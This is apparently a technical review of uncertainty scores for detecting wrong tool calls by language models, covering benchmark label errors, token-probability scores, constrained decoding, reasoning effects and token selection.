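Comparing two methods is easier than measuring either one, because both score the same responses and some of the random variation cancels out. The researchers take the difference in AUROC between two methods for each model and test whether the eight differences consistently favor one method. With eight models, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008, and only when one method has the higher AUROC on every model. The test could easily miss a modest but real advantage. Since four of the models come from one family and three from another, they may also be less independent than the test assumes.

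Counting how many of the ten task combinations a method wins would not be a substitute, because the combinations reuse the same requests. For that reason, Ye and colleagues decline to turn such counts into a significance test.

### How many labels are wrong

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts disagreed with the official verdict on 40 of 200 tasks from BFCL v4, a later version of the benchmark. They reviewed 496 tasks from four tool-use benchmarks, spending about 11 minutes on each, and disagreed with the verdict on 92 in total.

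The 20% error rate, which would ruin an uncertainty benchmark, doesn't carry over to the requests that Ye and colleagues use. BFCL v4 includes multi-turn conversations in which the model changes a simulated environment and a program compares the environment's final state with the expected one. The faults that Vaghasiya and colleagues describe arise in this comparison. The program fails a model over a difference in punctuation or in a part of the environment unrelated to the request, and it sometimes stops before the model has corrected itself. Vaghasiya and colleagues closely inspected 50 multi-turn tasks and found that 20 of the 25 official failures were mismatched states, only some of them genuine mistakes. Their paper doesn't break the 40 disagreements down by type of task. Ye and colleagues compare calls rather than states, so their labels can't contain this kind of error.

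More relevant evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who rewrote BFCL's AST checker and ran both versions on 2,351 single-turn responses from GPT-5.3-chat. The original marked about 373 wrong. The new checker accepted 67 of those, or 18%, and rejected 6 that the original had accepted.

They trace the disagreements across several datasets to a few faults in the original checker. It requires lists to be in the reference's order, so it rejects a book search for "haunted house" and "mystery" if the reference lists them in the opposite order. It treats "15 June" and "15th June" as different dates. It also crashes on some nested arguments and marks the response wrong, even when the response is identical to the reference.

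The 67 is an estimate, because the new checker can also make mistakes. It accepts two phrases as equivalent if a small language model rates them as similar enough, which is a risky way to compare values. The set also includes requests with real-world functions contributed by users. Ye and colleagues don't use those requests, so the rate on their 1,000 requests may be different.

Reference labels can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues had three people review the labels for 300 of PluginEval's requests. On the 250 that needed a call, the reviewers confirmed the arguments in 98.0%, 96.4% and 97.6% of cases. They agreed fairly well about which ones were faulty, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

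For PluginEval's references, several models proposed calls, a program compared each call with the schema, the system ran it, and other models judged the content of its arguments and result. In one test, removing the content check raised the share of bad calls that got through from 0% to 78%. A call that fits the schema and runs without an error can easily return something irrelevant.

Benchmarks built with less care contain more errors. In ConFETTI, a set of 506 turns from conversations written by people, Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 references, or 14%. In one of these, the user asks for the balance of a savings account, but the reference gives the number of the checking account. They also edited 86 inputs, mostly to add a year that a model couldn't infer, such as 2023 for "the 25th of December". GPT-5 flagged suspicious entries and a person decided on each, but nobody reviewed the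 entries that GPT-5 didn't flag, so the number of errors may be higher.

A developer who builds a test set for one application needs correct references and a correct checker. BFCL's checker is suited to BFCL's own format. On ConFETTI, it marked all of GPT-5.3-chat's responses wrong, while the rewritten checker accepted 53%. Generating requests with a language model saves labour, and Greenstein and colleagues found that the request and the call agree better when the call is written first. But roughly 20% to 50% of their raw output, depending on the stage, was unusable until they tightened their filters.

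### What wrong labels do to an AUROC

The two best estimates suggest that careful single-turn benchmarks label perhaps 3% of correct calls as wrong. BFCL's original checker rejected 3.3% of the GPT-5.3-chat responses that the rewritten checker judged correct. PluginEval's reviewers rejected between 2% and 3.6% of the reference arguments, and a wrong reference usually causes a correct call to be labeled as an error.

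That sounds harmless, but correct calls greatly outnumber wrong ones. Take 1,000 calls, of which 100 are wrong, and a score with a true AUROC of 0.80. Suppose the labelling is slightly worse than those estimates and marks 45 of the 900 correct calls as wrong, or 5%, at random. The group labelled wrong now has 145 members. A call drawn from it is truly wrong with probability 100/145, and then it outscores a correct call 80% of the time. Otherwise it is a correct call in disguise, and it outscores another correct call half the time. The measured AUROC is

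(100 × 0.80 + 45 × 0.50) / 145 ≈ 0.71.

With 30 mislabelled calls, closer to the 3% estimate, it would be 0.73.

Mislabelling wrong calls as correct has little effect on the measured AUROC. If 5 of the 100 wrong calls had instead been labelled correct, they would be mixed in with 900 correct ones, and the AUROC would still round to 0.80.

Random labeling errors also reduce the differences between methods. If a second score has a true AUROC of 0.76, its measured AUROC is 0.68 with the 45 wrong labels, so a gap of 0.04 shrinks to less than 0.03. The better score still has the higher measured AUROC on average, but the gap is harder to distinguish from chance.

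By the same arithmetic, published results may be too low. The best general method that Ye and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.76 on the four pooled tasks, where about 127 responses per model are labeled "wrong". If 30 of those were really correct and the labeling errors were random, the true AUROC would be about 0.84. This is only an illustration, since nobody has audited those labels.

The problem is worse for more capable models. If a model makes 40 wrong calls in 1,000 and 5% of the correct ones are mislabelled, 48 of the 88 calls labelled wrong would be correct, and a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.64. The damaging labelling errors are all in the small group labelled wrong, so people can find them by reviewing only that group. In the example with 145 such calls, this would take about 26 hours at the 11 minutes per transcript that Vaghasiya and colleagues needed, and single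 calls should take less time than their long transcripts.

### Labels that favour a method

Random errors in the correctness labels pull every method's result towards 0.5. Errors that correlate with a method's uncertainty score are worse because they can change which method wins. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) proves this in general and demonstrates it with errors related to the length of written answers.

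Many researchers had labelled answers as correct or incorrect by how many words they share with a reference. One popular measure, ROUGE-L, also penalises extra words, so it can mark a long answer wrong even when it is right. Long answers also tend to get lower sequence probabilities, so sequence probability appears to detect errors when both measures are penalising length.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight scoring methods under seven ways of labelling answers as correct or incorrect, using four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the methods changed with the labels. Counting the tokens in an answer was competitive with real uncertainty methods when the labels came from word overlap, but it came last when they came from a language model acting as judge. They also had people label 450 answers, and the language model judges agreed with those labels more than the other labelling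 methods did. Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced semantic entropy, were among those who had used ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure, to label answers.

AST matching has no obvious preference for short calls, but Ye and colleagues test for one by including the number of tokens as a scoring method. If labels and scores shared a length bias, token count would have a suspiciously high AUROC. Its AUROC is between 0.49 and 0.58 within the four answerable tasks, which is close to guessing. It rises to 0.61 when all four tasks are pooled and 0.64 when only Multiple and Parallel-Multiple are pooled.

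The higher figures probably reflect real difficulty. Responses with several calls are longer than those with one, and they are wrong more often (21% of the time in Parallel-Multiple, against 10% in Multiple). Adding the unwanted calls from Irrelevance brings the figure back to about 0.5, presumably because those calls are short and always wrong. So length bias doesn't seem to explain the results, although token count alone can't distinguish biased labels from harder requests.

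It also cannot reveal a bias unrelated to length. For example, in a hotel search, a model might assign similar probabilities to "New York" and "NYC" and write "NYC", while the reference lists only "New York". The call is labelled wrong and its uncertainty score is high, so the score is counted as correctly flagging an error, even though the hotel service would have accepted the call. If the reference listed both names, the same score would count as a false alarm.

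Such cases could easily change which method appears better. In the earlier example, the 45 mislabelled calls lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.71 because their scores were typical of correct calls. An equally good method that scored them above 90% of the other correct calls would have a measured AUROC of at least 0.83, so the two methods would appear at least 0.12 apart.

Grouping samples by AST matching risks sharing errors with the labels, because the grouping uses BFCL's parser and the labels come from BFCL's checker. If both treat reordered keyword arguments as a different call, a model that varies the order gets a higher entropy, and its response may be mislabelled for the same reason. Santilli and colleagues warn of a similar overlap when one language model serves as both the judge and part of the scoring method. A labelling rule that shares no code with any of the methods would avoid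 this overlap.

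## Scoring a call from its token probabilities

The uncertainty scores that require the least computation use the token probabilities the model already computed when it wrote the call. They need no further samples and no second model. They differ only in how they combine these probabilities into one number, but that choice affects how well a score ranks wrong calls above correct ones and how well it works as a probability.

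### The largest loss, the average and the sum

The loss of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, ℓ = −ln *p*. A token with a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and the loss grows as the probability falls. For a call of *n* tokens, Ye and colleagues compare three scores:

```
MAX   = the largest of ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ..., ℓₙ
AVG   = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ... + ℓₙ) / n
G-NLL =  ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ... + ℓₙ
```

Raising *e* to the power of minus each score turns it back into a probability. The result is the probability of the least likely token for MAX, the geometric mean of the token probabilities for AVG, and the probability of the whole call for G-NLL.

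Suppose that the bank's customer has only one saved contact called Maria but has mentioned two prices for the hotel. The model writes this call:

```
transfer_money(amount=250, recipient='Maria Keller')
```

Say the call is 12 tokens long and nine of them have a probability of 1. The other three are:

| Token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| `transfer`, which begins the function name | 0.99 | 0.010 |
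| `250`, the amount | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| `'`, the opening quotation mark | 0.60 | 0.511 |

G-NLL is the sum of the losses, 0.744, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.48 for the whole call. AVG is 0.744 / 12, or 0.062, which corresponds to about 0.94. MAX is 0.511, which corresponds to 0.60. The call looks fairly safe by AVG, but by G-NLL it looks about as likely to be wrong as right.

The quotation mark accounts for more than two-thirds of G-NLL and all of MAX, although a call with double quotes would send Maria the same 250 euros. The uncertainty that matters is about the amount. Changing one thing at a time shows what affects each score.

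| Call | MAX | AVG | G-NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original call | 0.511 | 0.062 | 0.744 |
| The amount has a probability of 0.61 | 0.511 | 0.085 | 1.015 |
| The quotation mark has a probability of 1 | 0.223 | 0.019 | 0.233 |
| The call has 28 more tokens, all with a probability of 1 | 0.511 | 0.019 | 0.744 |
| A different call: 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.808 |

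MAX depends on a single token. It stays the same when the model gives the amount a much lower probability, because the quotation mark is still the least likely token. It also gives a very low score to the call with 40 slightly uncertain tokens, even though the whole call has a probability of only 0.45.

Adding predictable tokens to a call lowers its AVG. The 28 extra tokens could be parameter names and punctuation, which don't make the transfer any safer, yet they reduce AVG by 70%.

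G-NLL rises with every uncertain token, and tokens with a probability of 1 add nothing to it. Its weakness is that it counts harmless uncertainty in full, so an obvious refinement is to leave out tokens such as the quotation mark. None of the three scores can detect an error the model makes with high confidence, so their values here would not change if Maria Keller were the wrong person.

### How well the scores rank wrong calls

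G-NLL had the highest average AUROC of the three on every BFCL task and combination except Parallel, where AVG was 0.01 ahead. These are Ye and colleagues' averages over eight models:

| Requests | MAX | AVG | G-NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Multiple | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Parallel | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Simple and Multiple | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
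| Simple and Parallel | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Multiple and Parallel-Multiple | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| All four tasks | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Simple and Irrelevance | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| All four and Irrelevance | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

An AUROC of 0.76 is useful for deciding which calls to check, but when a wrong call is paired with a correct one, the wrong call gets the lower uncertainty score about a quarter of the time. Ye and colleagues note that the best methods do about as well on free-text answers.

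AVG and G-NLL rank calls of equal length identically, so any difference between them comes from length. G-NLL leads by 0.02 when every request in a pool needs one call, as in Simple and Multiple, and by 0.04 to 0.06 when the pool also includes requests that need several. Responses with several calls are longer and more often wrong, and AVG removes that information by dividing by length. The unwanted calls from Irrelevance are short and always wrong, and adding them cuts G-NLL's lead to 0.01.

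This explanation is an inference from the averages. If it is right, G-NLL's advantage over AVG depends on the mix of requests, and AVG might do equally well in an application whose long calls are no riskier than its short ones. Most of the differences between the two are also smaller than the standard errors, and Ye and colleagues report no paired test among these three scores.

Token probabilities also carry some information in longer tasks. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, scored individual steps in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The average loss of the call's tokens had AUROCs of 0.72, 0.73 and 0.80 for three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, each measured on 303 to 337 steps. The AUROC stayed between 0.72 and 0.82 when the researchers planted malicious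 instructions or tampered with the tools. They didn't test the sum, so their results don't show whether G-NLL would have done better. Across all models and conditions, they left out 311 of 4,147 steps because the model hadn't made a required call, so there were no tokens to score.

The probability of the function name alone seems to be a less dependable score. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested this score on BFCL with four models, and it did no better than chance on one of them, Gemma 3 4B. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so these results are rough. In the transfer call, the name has a probability of 0.99 whatever the model writes for the amount.

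### How well the scores work as probabilities

Once the scores are converted back into probabilities, they can be compared with the share of correct calls. Ye and colleagues use a smoothed expected calibration error, which avoids sudden jumps at the edges of bins. On the four pooled tasks, the error was 0.075 for MAX and 0.147 for G-NLL, and AVG was the worst calibrated. G-NLL was underconfident, meaning that its probabilities were mostly lower than the share of correct calls. MAX was slightly underconfident, and AVG was strongly overconfident.

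The probability of a whole call can't be higher than that of its least likely token, and the geometric mean of its token probabilities can't be lower than that token's probability. So for every call, G-NLL gives the lowest confidence, MAX an equal or higher one, and AVG the highest, as with the 0.48, 0.60 and 0.94 for the transfer.

AVG is overconfident because function calls are so predictable. The average token probability on these requests was 0.97, but fewer than 90% of the responses were correct. One plausible reason for G-NLL's underconfidence is that the same call can be written with different quotation marks. When a model splits its probability between two versions of a correct call, each version's probability is lower than the probability that the model is right.

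MAX is therefore the best calibrated of the three, although its AUROC on the same requests is 0.04 below G-NLL's. A developer with some labelled calls can recalibrate G-NLL without changing how it ranks calls.

### Evidence from text-to-SQL

Researchers had already compared similar scores on text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. As in function calling, the output follows a formal grammar, uses names from a schema in the prompt, and goes to software that runs it.

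In *Text-to-SQL Calibration*, Ramachandran and Sarawagi (2024) tested scores on two public benchmarks, Spider and BIRD, with 2,568 questions about 31 databases. They compared the product of the token probabilities, which ranks queries exactly as G-NLL does, with the smallest token probability (the counterpart of MAX) and the geometric mean (the counterpart of AVG). They also tested a self-check, in which a model reads the query and labels it "correct" or "incorrect". The table gives the AUROC for two sizes of Llama, an open model.

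| Score | Spider, Llama 8B | Spider, Llama 70B | BIRD, Llama 8B | BIRD, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.785 | 0.797 | 0.746 | 0.747 |
| Smallest probability | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.655 |
| Geometric mean | 0.620 | 0.580 | 0.697 | 0.692 |
| Self-check | 0.489 | 0.804 | 0.588 | 0.796 |

The product beat the other ways of combining token probabilities in all four columns, and its margin was wider than G-NLL's on function calls. On Spider, the geometric mean was 0.165 behind the product with the smaller model. The margin may be wider because SQL queries vary more in length and the longer ones are harder, but the paper doesn't test this.

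The claim in the paper's subtitle that there is "no need to ask" the model whether its query is correct holds for Llama 8B, whose self-check was no better than guessing on Spider. But Llama 70B's self-check was level with the product on Spider and clearly better on BIRD. The case for using token probabilities instead of asking is therefore strongest for small models, the kind that Ye and colleagues tested.

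The product's advantage in calibration was less consistent. With Llama 8B after Platt scaling, its calibration error on Spider was 10.2 percentage points, against 13.2 for the geometric mean. On BIRD its error was slightly higher than the geometric mean's, at 8.3 points against 6.4, even though the product ranked queries best.

In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) later tested such scores on databases and query structures that the models had not been trained on. They scored each query by its most uncertain token, measured by the entropy of the model's probabilities for all the tokens it could have written there. Rules based on this score caught most of the wrong queries but also rejected many correct ones. With a fine-tuned T5-3B model, the rule caught 82% of the errors on new databases, but the loss of correct queries offset much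 of the benefit.

The rules worked better on a set of questions about hospital records, some of which the database couldn't answer. Somov and Tutubalina found that the score was more likely to catch an unanswerable question than an ordinary mistake in a query. The pattern is similar for function calls, where G-NLL's AUROC rises from 0.77 on Simple to 0.81 when the pool includes unwanted calls. Somov and Tutubalina didn't test the product of the probabilities, so their results give little evidence about whether it would degrade as much on unfamiliar databases. The results do suggest that a threshold chosen on one set of functions may block too many correct calls on another.

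### Missing and altered probabilities

MAX, AVG and G-NLL need only the probability of each written token, but many closed models return no token probabilities, which rules out all three scores. Others return only some. Somov and Tutubalina couldn't get the probabilities of all possible tokens from a GPT model, so they couldn't compute entropies and instead used an average over the tokens it had written.

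A developer can also use an open model to compute the token probabilities of a call that a closed model wrote. Ramachandran and Sarawagi similarly used Llama to score queries written by other models. The result measures how likely the open model would have been to write the call, so it may miss uncertainty that is specific to the closed model.

Even when probabilities are available, they may have been changed by constrained decoding, a common way to guarantee that a call fits its schema. At each position, the software masks every token that could not lead to a valid call and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

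For one token, the calculation is short. Let *p*(*v*) be the model's probability for token *v*, and let *A* be the set of tokens that the schema allows at this position. The allowed tokens have a total probability of α, which Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the feasible mass. After masking, the remaining probabilities sum to α, so the software divides each of them by α:

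```
α    = the sum of p(v) over all v in A
q(v) = p(v) / α   if v is in A
q(v) = 0          otherwise
```

Taking logarithms gives −ln *q*(*v*) = −ln *p*(*v*) − ln(1/α). The token's loss falls by ln(1/α), which is large when the model gave most of its probability to tokens the schema forbids.

Suppose the bank changes its schema so that the recipient must be Maria Keller or Maria Santos, and a customer asks to pay Maria Lopez, who isn't a saved contact. After "Maria", the model gives "Lopez" a probability of 0.90, "Keller" 0.08 and "Santos" 0.02. The schema forbids "Lopez", so α is 0.10. Dividing by α raises "Keller" to 0.80 and "Santos" to 0.20. The loss for "Keller" drops from 2.53 to 0.22, which removes the best evidence that the call is about to pay the wrong person. If Maria Keller were the only contact, the loss would be zero.

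The same thing can happen at the first token, which often determines whether the model outputs a call or a sentence. If the application forces a call, the software masks every token that would begin a refusal, so the returned probabilities no longer show how likely a refusal was.

Masking divides the model's probability for a whole call by the product of the α values at every position. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and notes that masking never lowers the probability of a valid output. Masking can change how calls rank by G-NLL, because it lowers each call's G-NLL by an amount that depends on how much probability the mask removed from that call.

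*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a programmer needs the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0. The model's most likely function name is `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, and its second choice is the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`. The decoding software allows the model to begin with `matrix_` because other valid names start that way. It then masks `rank`, which had a probability of 99.59% at that point, and the most likely remaining choice is `matrix_power`, an unrelated function. Masking raises the probability of this wrong name from 0.20% to 57.70%, which lowers its loss under G-NLL from about 6.2 to 0.55.

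Masking can also remove noise. If the required format allowed only one style of quotation mark, the mark in the transfer call would have a probability of 1, and G-NLL would fall from 0.744 to 0.233. Nearly all of the remaining score would come from uncertainty about the amount. Masking could therefore improve or worsen error detection overall.

Researchers disagree about whether masking makes models less accurate. Reddy and colleagues argue that it pushes models towards wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and attribute most of the apparent harm to differences in prompts and output formats. Both groups use the same formula for the returned probabilities, but neither measures how masking changes AUROC.

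The models in Ye and colleagues' study sometimes invented parameters or wrote calls that didn't parse. Schema-constrained decoding would have prevented both errors, so the results describe probabilities without a mask and may not carry over to an application that uses one. A developer running an open model can avoid this problem by recording the probabilities before masking, or by passing the finished call through the model again without the mask. A low α could also serve as a warning, since it means the model was likely to write something the schema forbids.

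### When the model reasons before the call

Many current models write out their reasoning before they make a call. The probabilities of the call's tokens then depend on the reasoning as well as the request, and the reasoning may already determine most of the call.

Suppose again that the customer has two contacts called Maria. In 60% of runs the reasoning ends with Maria Keller as the payee, and in the other 40% with Maria Santos. Either way, the model then copies the chosen name into the call with a probability of 0.99. The loss for the name is therefore 0.01 in every run, even though the payee might well be different in another run. If the model had written the call without reasoning first and given "Keller" a probability of 0.6, the loss would have been 0.51. A score computed from the call alone leaves out the uncertainty in the reasoning.

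Experiments on written answers show this effect. In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared six models with and without reasoning on nine sets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic questions. Reasoning made the tokens of the final answer more probable and lowered their entropy. Correct answers still had lower entropy than wrong ones, so the probabilities still helped distinguish them.

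Reasoning makes models more accurate, so higher probabilities can be justified. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model that had to answer an algebra problem directly in JSON gave the wrong answer with a probability of 0.46. When it wrote a draft first, it gave the right answer with a probability of almost 1. Higher probabilities would be a problem if wrong answers became just as probable as right ones.

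In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found that they largely do in models that answer questions about images. The researchers measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The results below are for two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of math questions with pictures.

| | Accuracy | Ranking by answer probability | Ranking by agreement among ten samples |
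|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 64% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Reasoning on request | 70% | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| A version trained to reason | 80% | 0.01 | 0.77 |

As the model became more accurate, its answer's probability became almost useless for finding the remaining errors. Ranking answers by probability also worked less well on the other three sets of questions. Agreement among samples stayed much more reliable because each sample includes its own reasoning, but it also got worse on a set of pet photographs.

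Welch and colleagues also tested the cause by taking 3,900 answers in which the reasoning already mentioned the final answer, replacing those mentions with a placeholder, and recomputing the answer's probability. The rejection ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model had reached without reasoning. Replacing an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Much of the false confidence therefore came from the model repeating a conclusion it had already written.

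Nobody appears to have published this comparison for function calls, with one model making the same calls with and without reasoning. The calls in Ye and colleagues' experiments begin at the first output token, with no reasoning before them, so the results don't cover this case. The mechanism should apply at least as strongly to function calls, since the model can simply copy a name or an amount from its reasoning, but this is a prediction.

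Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*. They studied Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that reasons before it decides whether to call a function, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. They scored its responses by perplexity, which ranks them in the same order as AVG. In the original model, correct decisions tended to have lower perplexity than wrong ones, so the score was still informative despite the reasoning.

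That changed after the model was trained further with rewards for correct decisions. The proportion of wrong decisions with low uncertainty rose from 34.5% to 70.2%. A reward that also took perplexity into account restored much of the separation. Further training can therefore ruin a score that used to work, so developers should test the score again whenever the model changes. The experiment doesn't show how much the reasoning itself contributes.

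Adding the reasoning to the sum would not be a good fix because G-NLL would then mainly measure the reasoning's length, as with the free text of an email.

*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) proposes a more selective measure for mathematical problems. It averages the model's confidence over short, overlapping stretches of the reasoning and uses the lowest average, on the grounds that one very uncertain step can spoil the solution. But *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that, in the cases it studied, much of what this kind of filter detects is how long the reasoning is. It is still an open question whether the least confident stretch would reveal uncertainty between two Marias.

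## Which parts of a call carry the decision

G-NLL counts doubt about punctuation as much as doubt about an amount, so Ye and colleagues tried a version that adds up the losses of only the tokens they call "semantically meaningful". These are the tokens at positions where the model has to choose between options that probably lead to a correct call and options that probably lead to a wrong one. Leaving out the other tokens made G-NLL's probabilities more accurate but hardly changed how well it ranked calls.

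### Six choices

A model's response can involve up to six kinds of choice. The table shows them for the request about Rodin, which needs three calls: one for historical events, one for the value of *The Thinker* and one for the value of *The Kiss*.

| Choice | Tokens that settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether to call a function or refuse | the opening `[` |
| Which function to call | `history`, `get`, `get` |
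| Which parameter to use | `country`, `start`, `end`, `event`, `(s`, `artist`, `year` |
| Which value to give it | `1`, `8`, `0`, `0`, `War`, `The`, `Kiss` and so on |
| How many calls to make | the brackets that close a call or the whole list, such as `)]` |
| How many parameters to include | the commas between arguments, such as `",` |

The response was correct until near the end of its last call:

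```
get_sculpture_value(sculpture="The Kiss", artist="Auguste Rodin", year=1882)]
```

The next table shows which parts of this call count towards the restricted score.

| Text | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `get` | yes | begins the function's name |
| `_sculpture_value` | no | completes a name from the schema |
| `(s` | yes | begins the parameter `sculpture` |
| `culpture` | no | completes the parameter's name |
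| equals signs and opening quotation marks | no | the format requires them |
| `The Kiss`, `Auguste Rodin` | yes | values |
| `",` after each of these values | yes | the model could have closed the call instead |
| `artist`, `year` | yes | parameters |
| `1882` | yes | a value |
| `)]` | yes | ends the call and the list |

The model was somewhat uncertain at `year`, so the restricted score still gives some indication of the mistake. But the model's second choice, `specific`, would also have started a parameter that isn't in the schema. The call went wrong just before `year`, when the model wrote a comma after Rodin's name. Closing the bracket there would have made the call correct. The restricted score counts both the comma and `year`, so it includes any uncertainty at either one.

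The call for historical events contains the token `=["`, which opens a list of event types. The model gave some probability to `=['` instead, which means the same thing in Python. The schema requires a list for this parameter, so the bracket wasn't in question either. The full sum still counts the uncertainty about the quotation mark the same way as the uncertainty about `year`.

Every sampled response made the same three calls, including the extra year, and differed only in the quotation marks, so sampling didn't expose the mistake.

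### Sorting the tokens by rule

A short program sorts the tokens. It looks at the text of each token and of the one or two tokens before it, and it doesn't consult the schema. For responses written as a list of Python calls, it works roughly like this:

1. Keep the first token, which shows whether the model is making a call.
2. Keep any token that contains a comma or a closing bracket.
3. Keep whatever follows an equals sign, up to the next comma or closing bracket, as the argument's value.
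4. Keep the first token of each parameter name, which follows an opening bracket or the comma after a value.
5. Keep the first token of each function name, which follows the start of the list or the end of another call.
6. Drop everything else.

These rules only approximate the definition. Suppose a bank offers both `transfer_money` and `transfer_shares`, and the tokenizer splits each name after `transfer`. The second token determines which function is called, but the program drops it as a mere completion of the function name. The program also keeps the `e` that completes "Auguste", although hardly anything else could follow.

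The result also depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. In the Rodin response, the quotation mark is in the same token as the equals sign, so the program drops it. In the earlier call that paid Maria Keller, the quotation mark was a separate token after the equals sign. The program would treat it as the start of the value and keep it, even though it was the largest source of harmless doubt in that call.

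Ministral writes its calls in JSON, which needs a different program. An opening quotation mark usually separates a colon from the name or text value that follows, so the program looks two tokens back for the colon. It also drops the comma before `arguments`, because that field always follows the function's name. From the start of a name or value, it keeps everything up to the next quotation mark, so it keeps whole function names and would include the tokens that distinguish `transfer_money` from `transfer_shares`.

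Writing a program for a new format takes little work. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 their Python version and ten example outputs in each format, and asked for a JSON version. The generated program kept 57% of Ministral's tokens, compared with 54% for the handwritten one, and the AUROC differed by 0.001 on average. Scoring also takes little compute; a laptop computed the scores for one model on one set of tasks in less than a minute.

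### Better calibration, much the same ranking

The table compares G-NLL over all tokens with G-NLL over the kept tokens. The first two columns of numbers are AUROCs averaged over the eight models. The last column is the median of the per-model differences between the two scores, as reported by Ye and colleagues.

| Requests | All tokens | Kept tokens | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.77 | 0.78 | −0.012 |
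| Multiple | 0.76 | 0.76 | −0.004 |
| Parallel | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.000 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 0.76 | 0.78 | +0.017 |
| Simple and Multiple | 0.77 | 0.78 | −0.005 |
| Simple and Parallel | 0.75 | 0.76 | −0.012 |
| Multiple and Parallel-Multiple | 0.77 | 0.79 | +0.009 |
| All four tasks | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.000 |
| Simple and Irrelevance | 0.81 | 0.82 | +0.007 |
| All four and Irrelevance | 0.78 | 0.80 | +0.005 |

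The average scores improve slightly but consistently, while the median differences are negative as often as positive. On the four pooled tasks, the average rises from 0.76 to 0.78 but the median difference is zero. About half the models must have gained nothing or lost a little, while larger gains on a few others raised the average. None of the ten differences is statistically significant (the smallest p-value is 0.25). With only eight models, the test could miss a modest benefit, but these results give a developer using a different model little reason to expect one.

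Ye and colleagues changed the paper's claims accordingly. In the original abstract, which also appeared on Apple's website, they wrote that single-sample methods "can be improved by selecting only semantically meaningful tokens". The original text described the gains as small but consistent. The revised abstract says that the selection leaves discrimination, meaning the ranking of wrong calls above correct ones, "essentially unchanged". It reports that the selection improves calibration and, by smaller margins, brings some benefit when an application abstains. The revision seems right to me because the paired comparison contradicts the claim that the gains were consistent.

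The reason the ranking barely moves is less clear. The model probably gave most of the dropped tokens a probability of almost 1, so they added almost nothing to the sum. Uncertainty about punctuation may also be a weak sign of errors, if a model that is unsure how to write a list is also more likely to put the wrong items in it.

The effect on calibration is larger. On the four pooled tasks, G-NLL's calibration error fell from 0.147 to 0.091 and MAX's from 0.075 to 0.053, while AVG's hardly changed. G-NLL also improved on almost all the other sets of requests.

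Part of G-NLL's improvement comes from summing over fewer tokens. A token's loss is never negative, so leaving tokens out can only lower the sum and raise the probability computed from it. This improves calibration because G-NLL's probabilities were mostly too low. Dropping any uncertain tokens would also raise them, so better calibration alone is weak evidence that the rules pick the right tokens to drop. Dropping the same number of tokens at random would be a useful control.

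Platt scaling can also correct probabilities that are too low, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that such a correction would shrink the differences in calibration between methods. The restriction is therefore most useful to a developer who has no labelled calls for fitting the scaling curve.

### Where the errors are

Models get some of the six choices wrong more often than others. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of 18 open models on 750 BFCL requests into six types. Its main analysis, which is of probes, leaves out four models because they made too many mistakes. The errors of the other 14 divide as follows.

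| Error | Share of errors | Can a comparison with the schema catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value of the right type | 41% | rarely |
| Value of the wrong type | 29% | yes |
| Output that doesn't parse | 14% | yes |
| Unneeded call | 6% | no |
| Missing required argument | 6% | yes |
| Invented function or parameter | 4% | yes |

About 70% of the errors were in argument values. Wrong values were the most common error for 13 of the 14 stronger models, while Phi-4 more often wrote output that didn't parse. Of the four weaker models, three mostly wrote unparseable output, and Llama-3.1-8B gave values of the wrong type on 37% of all requests.

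The requests in this set are less uniform than those in Ye and colleagues' benchmark. A fifth of them use Java or JavaScript functions, and these requests account for about 57% of the 14 models' errors. Qwen3-8B, for example, got 25 of the 600 Python requests wrong and 59 of the other 150. Wrong types may be less common in an application that uses only Python or JSON.

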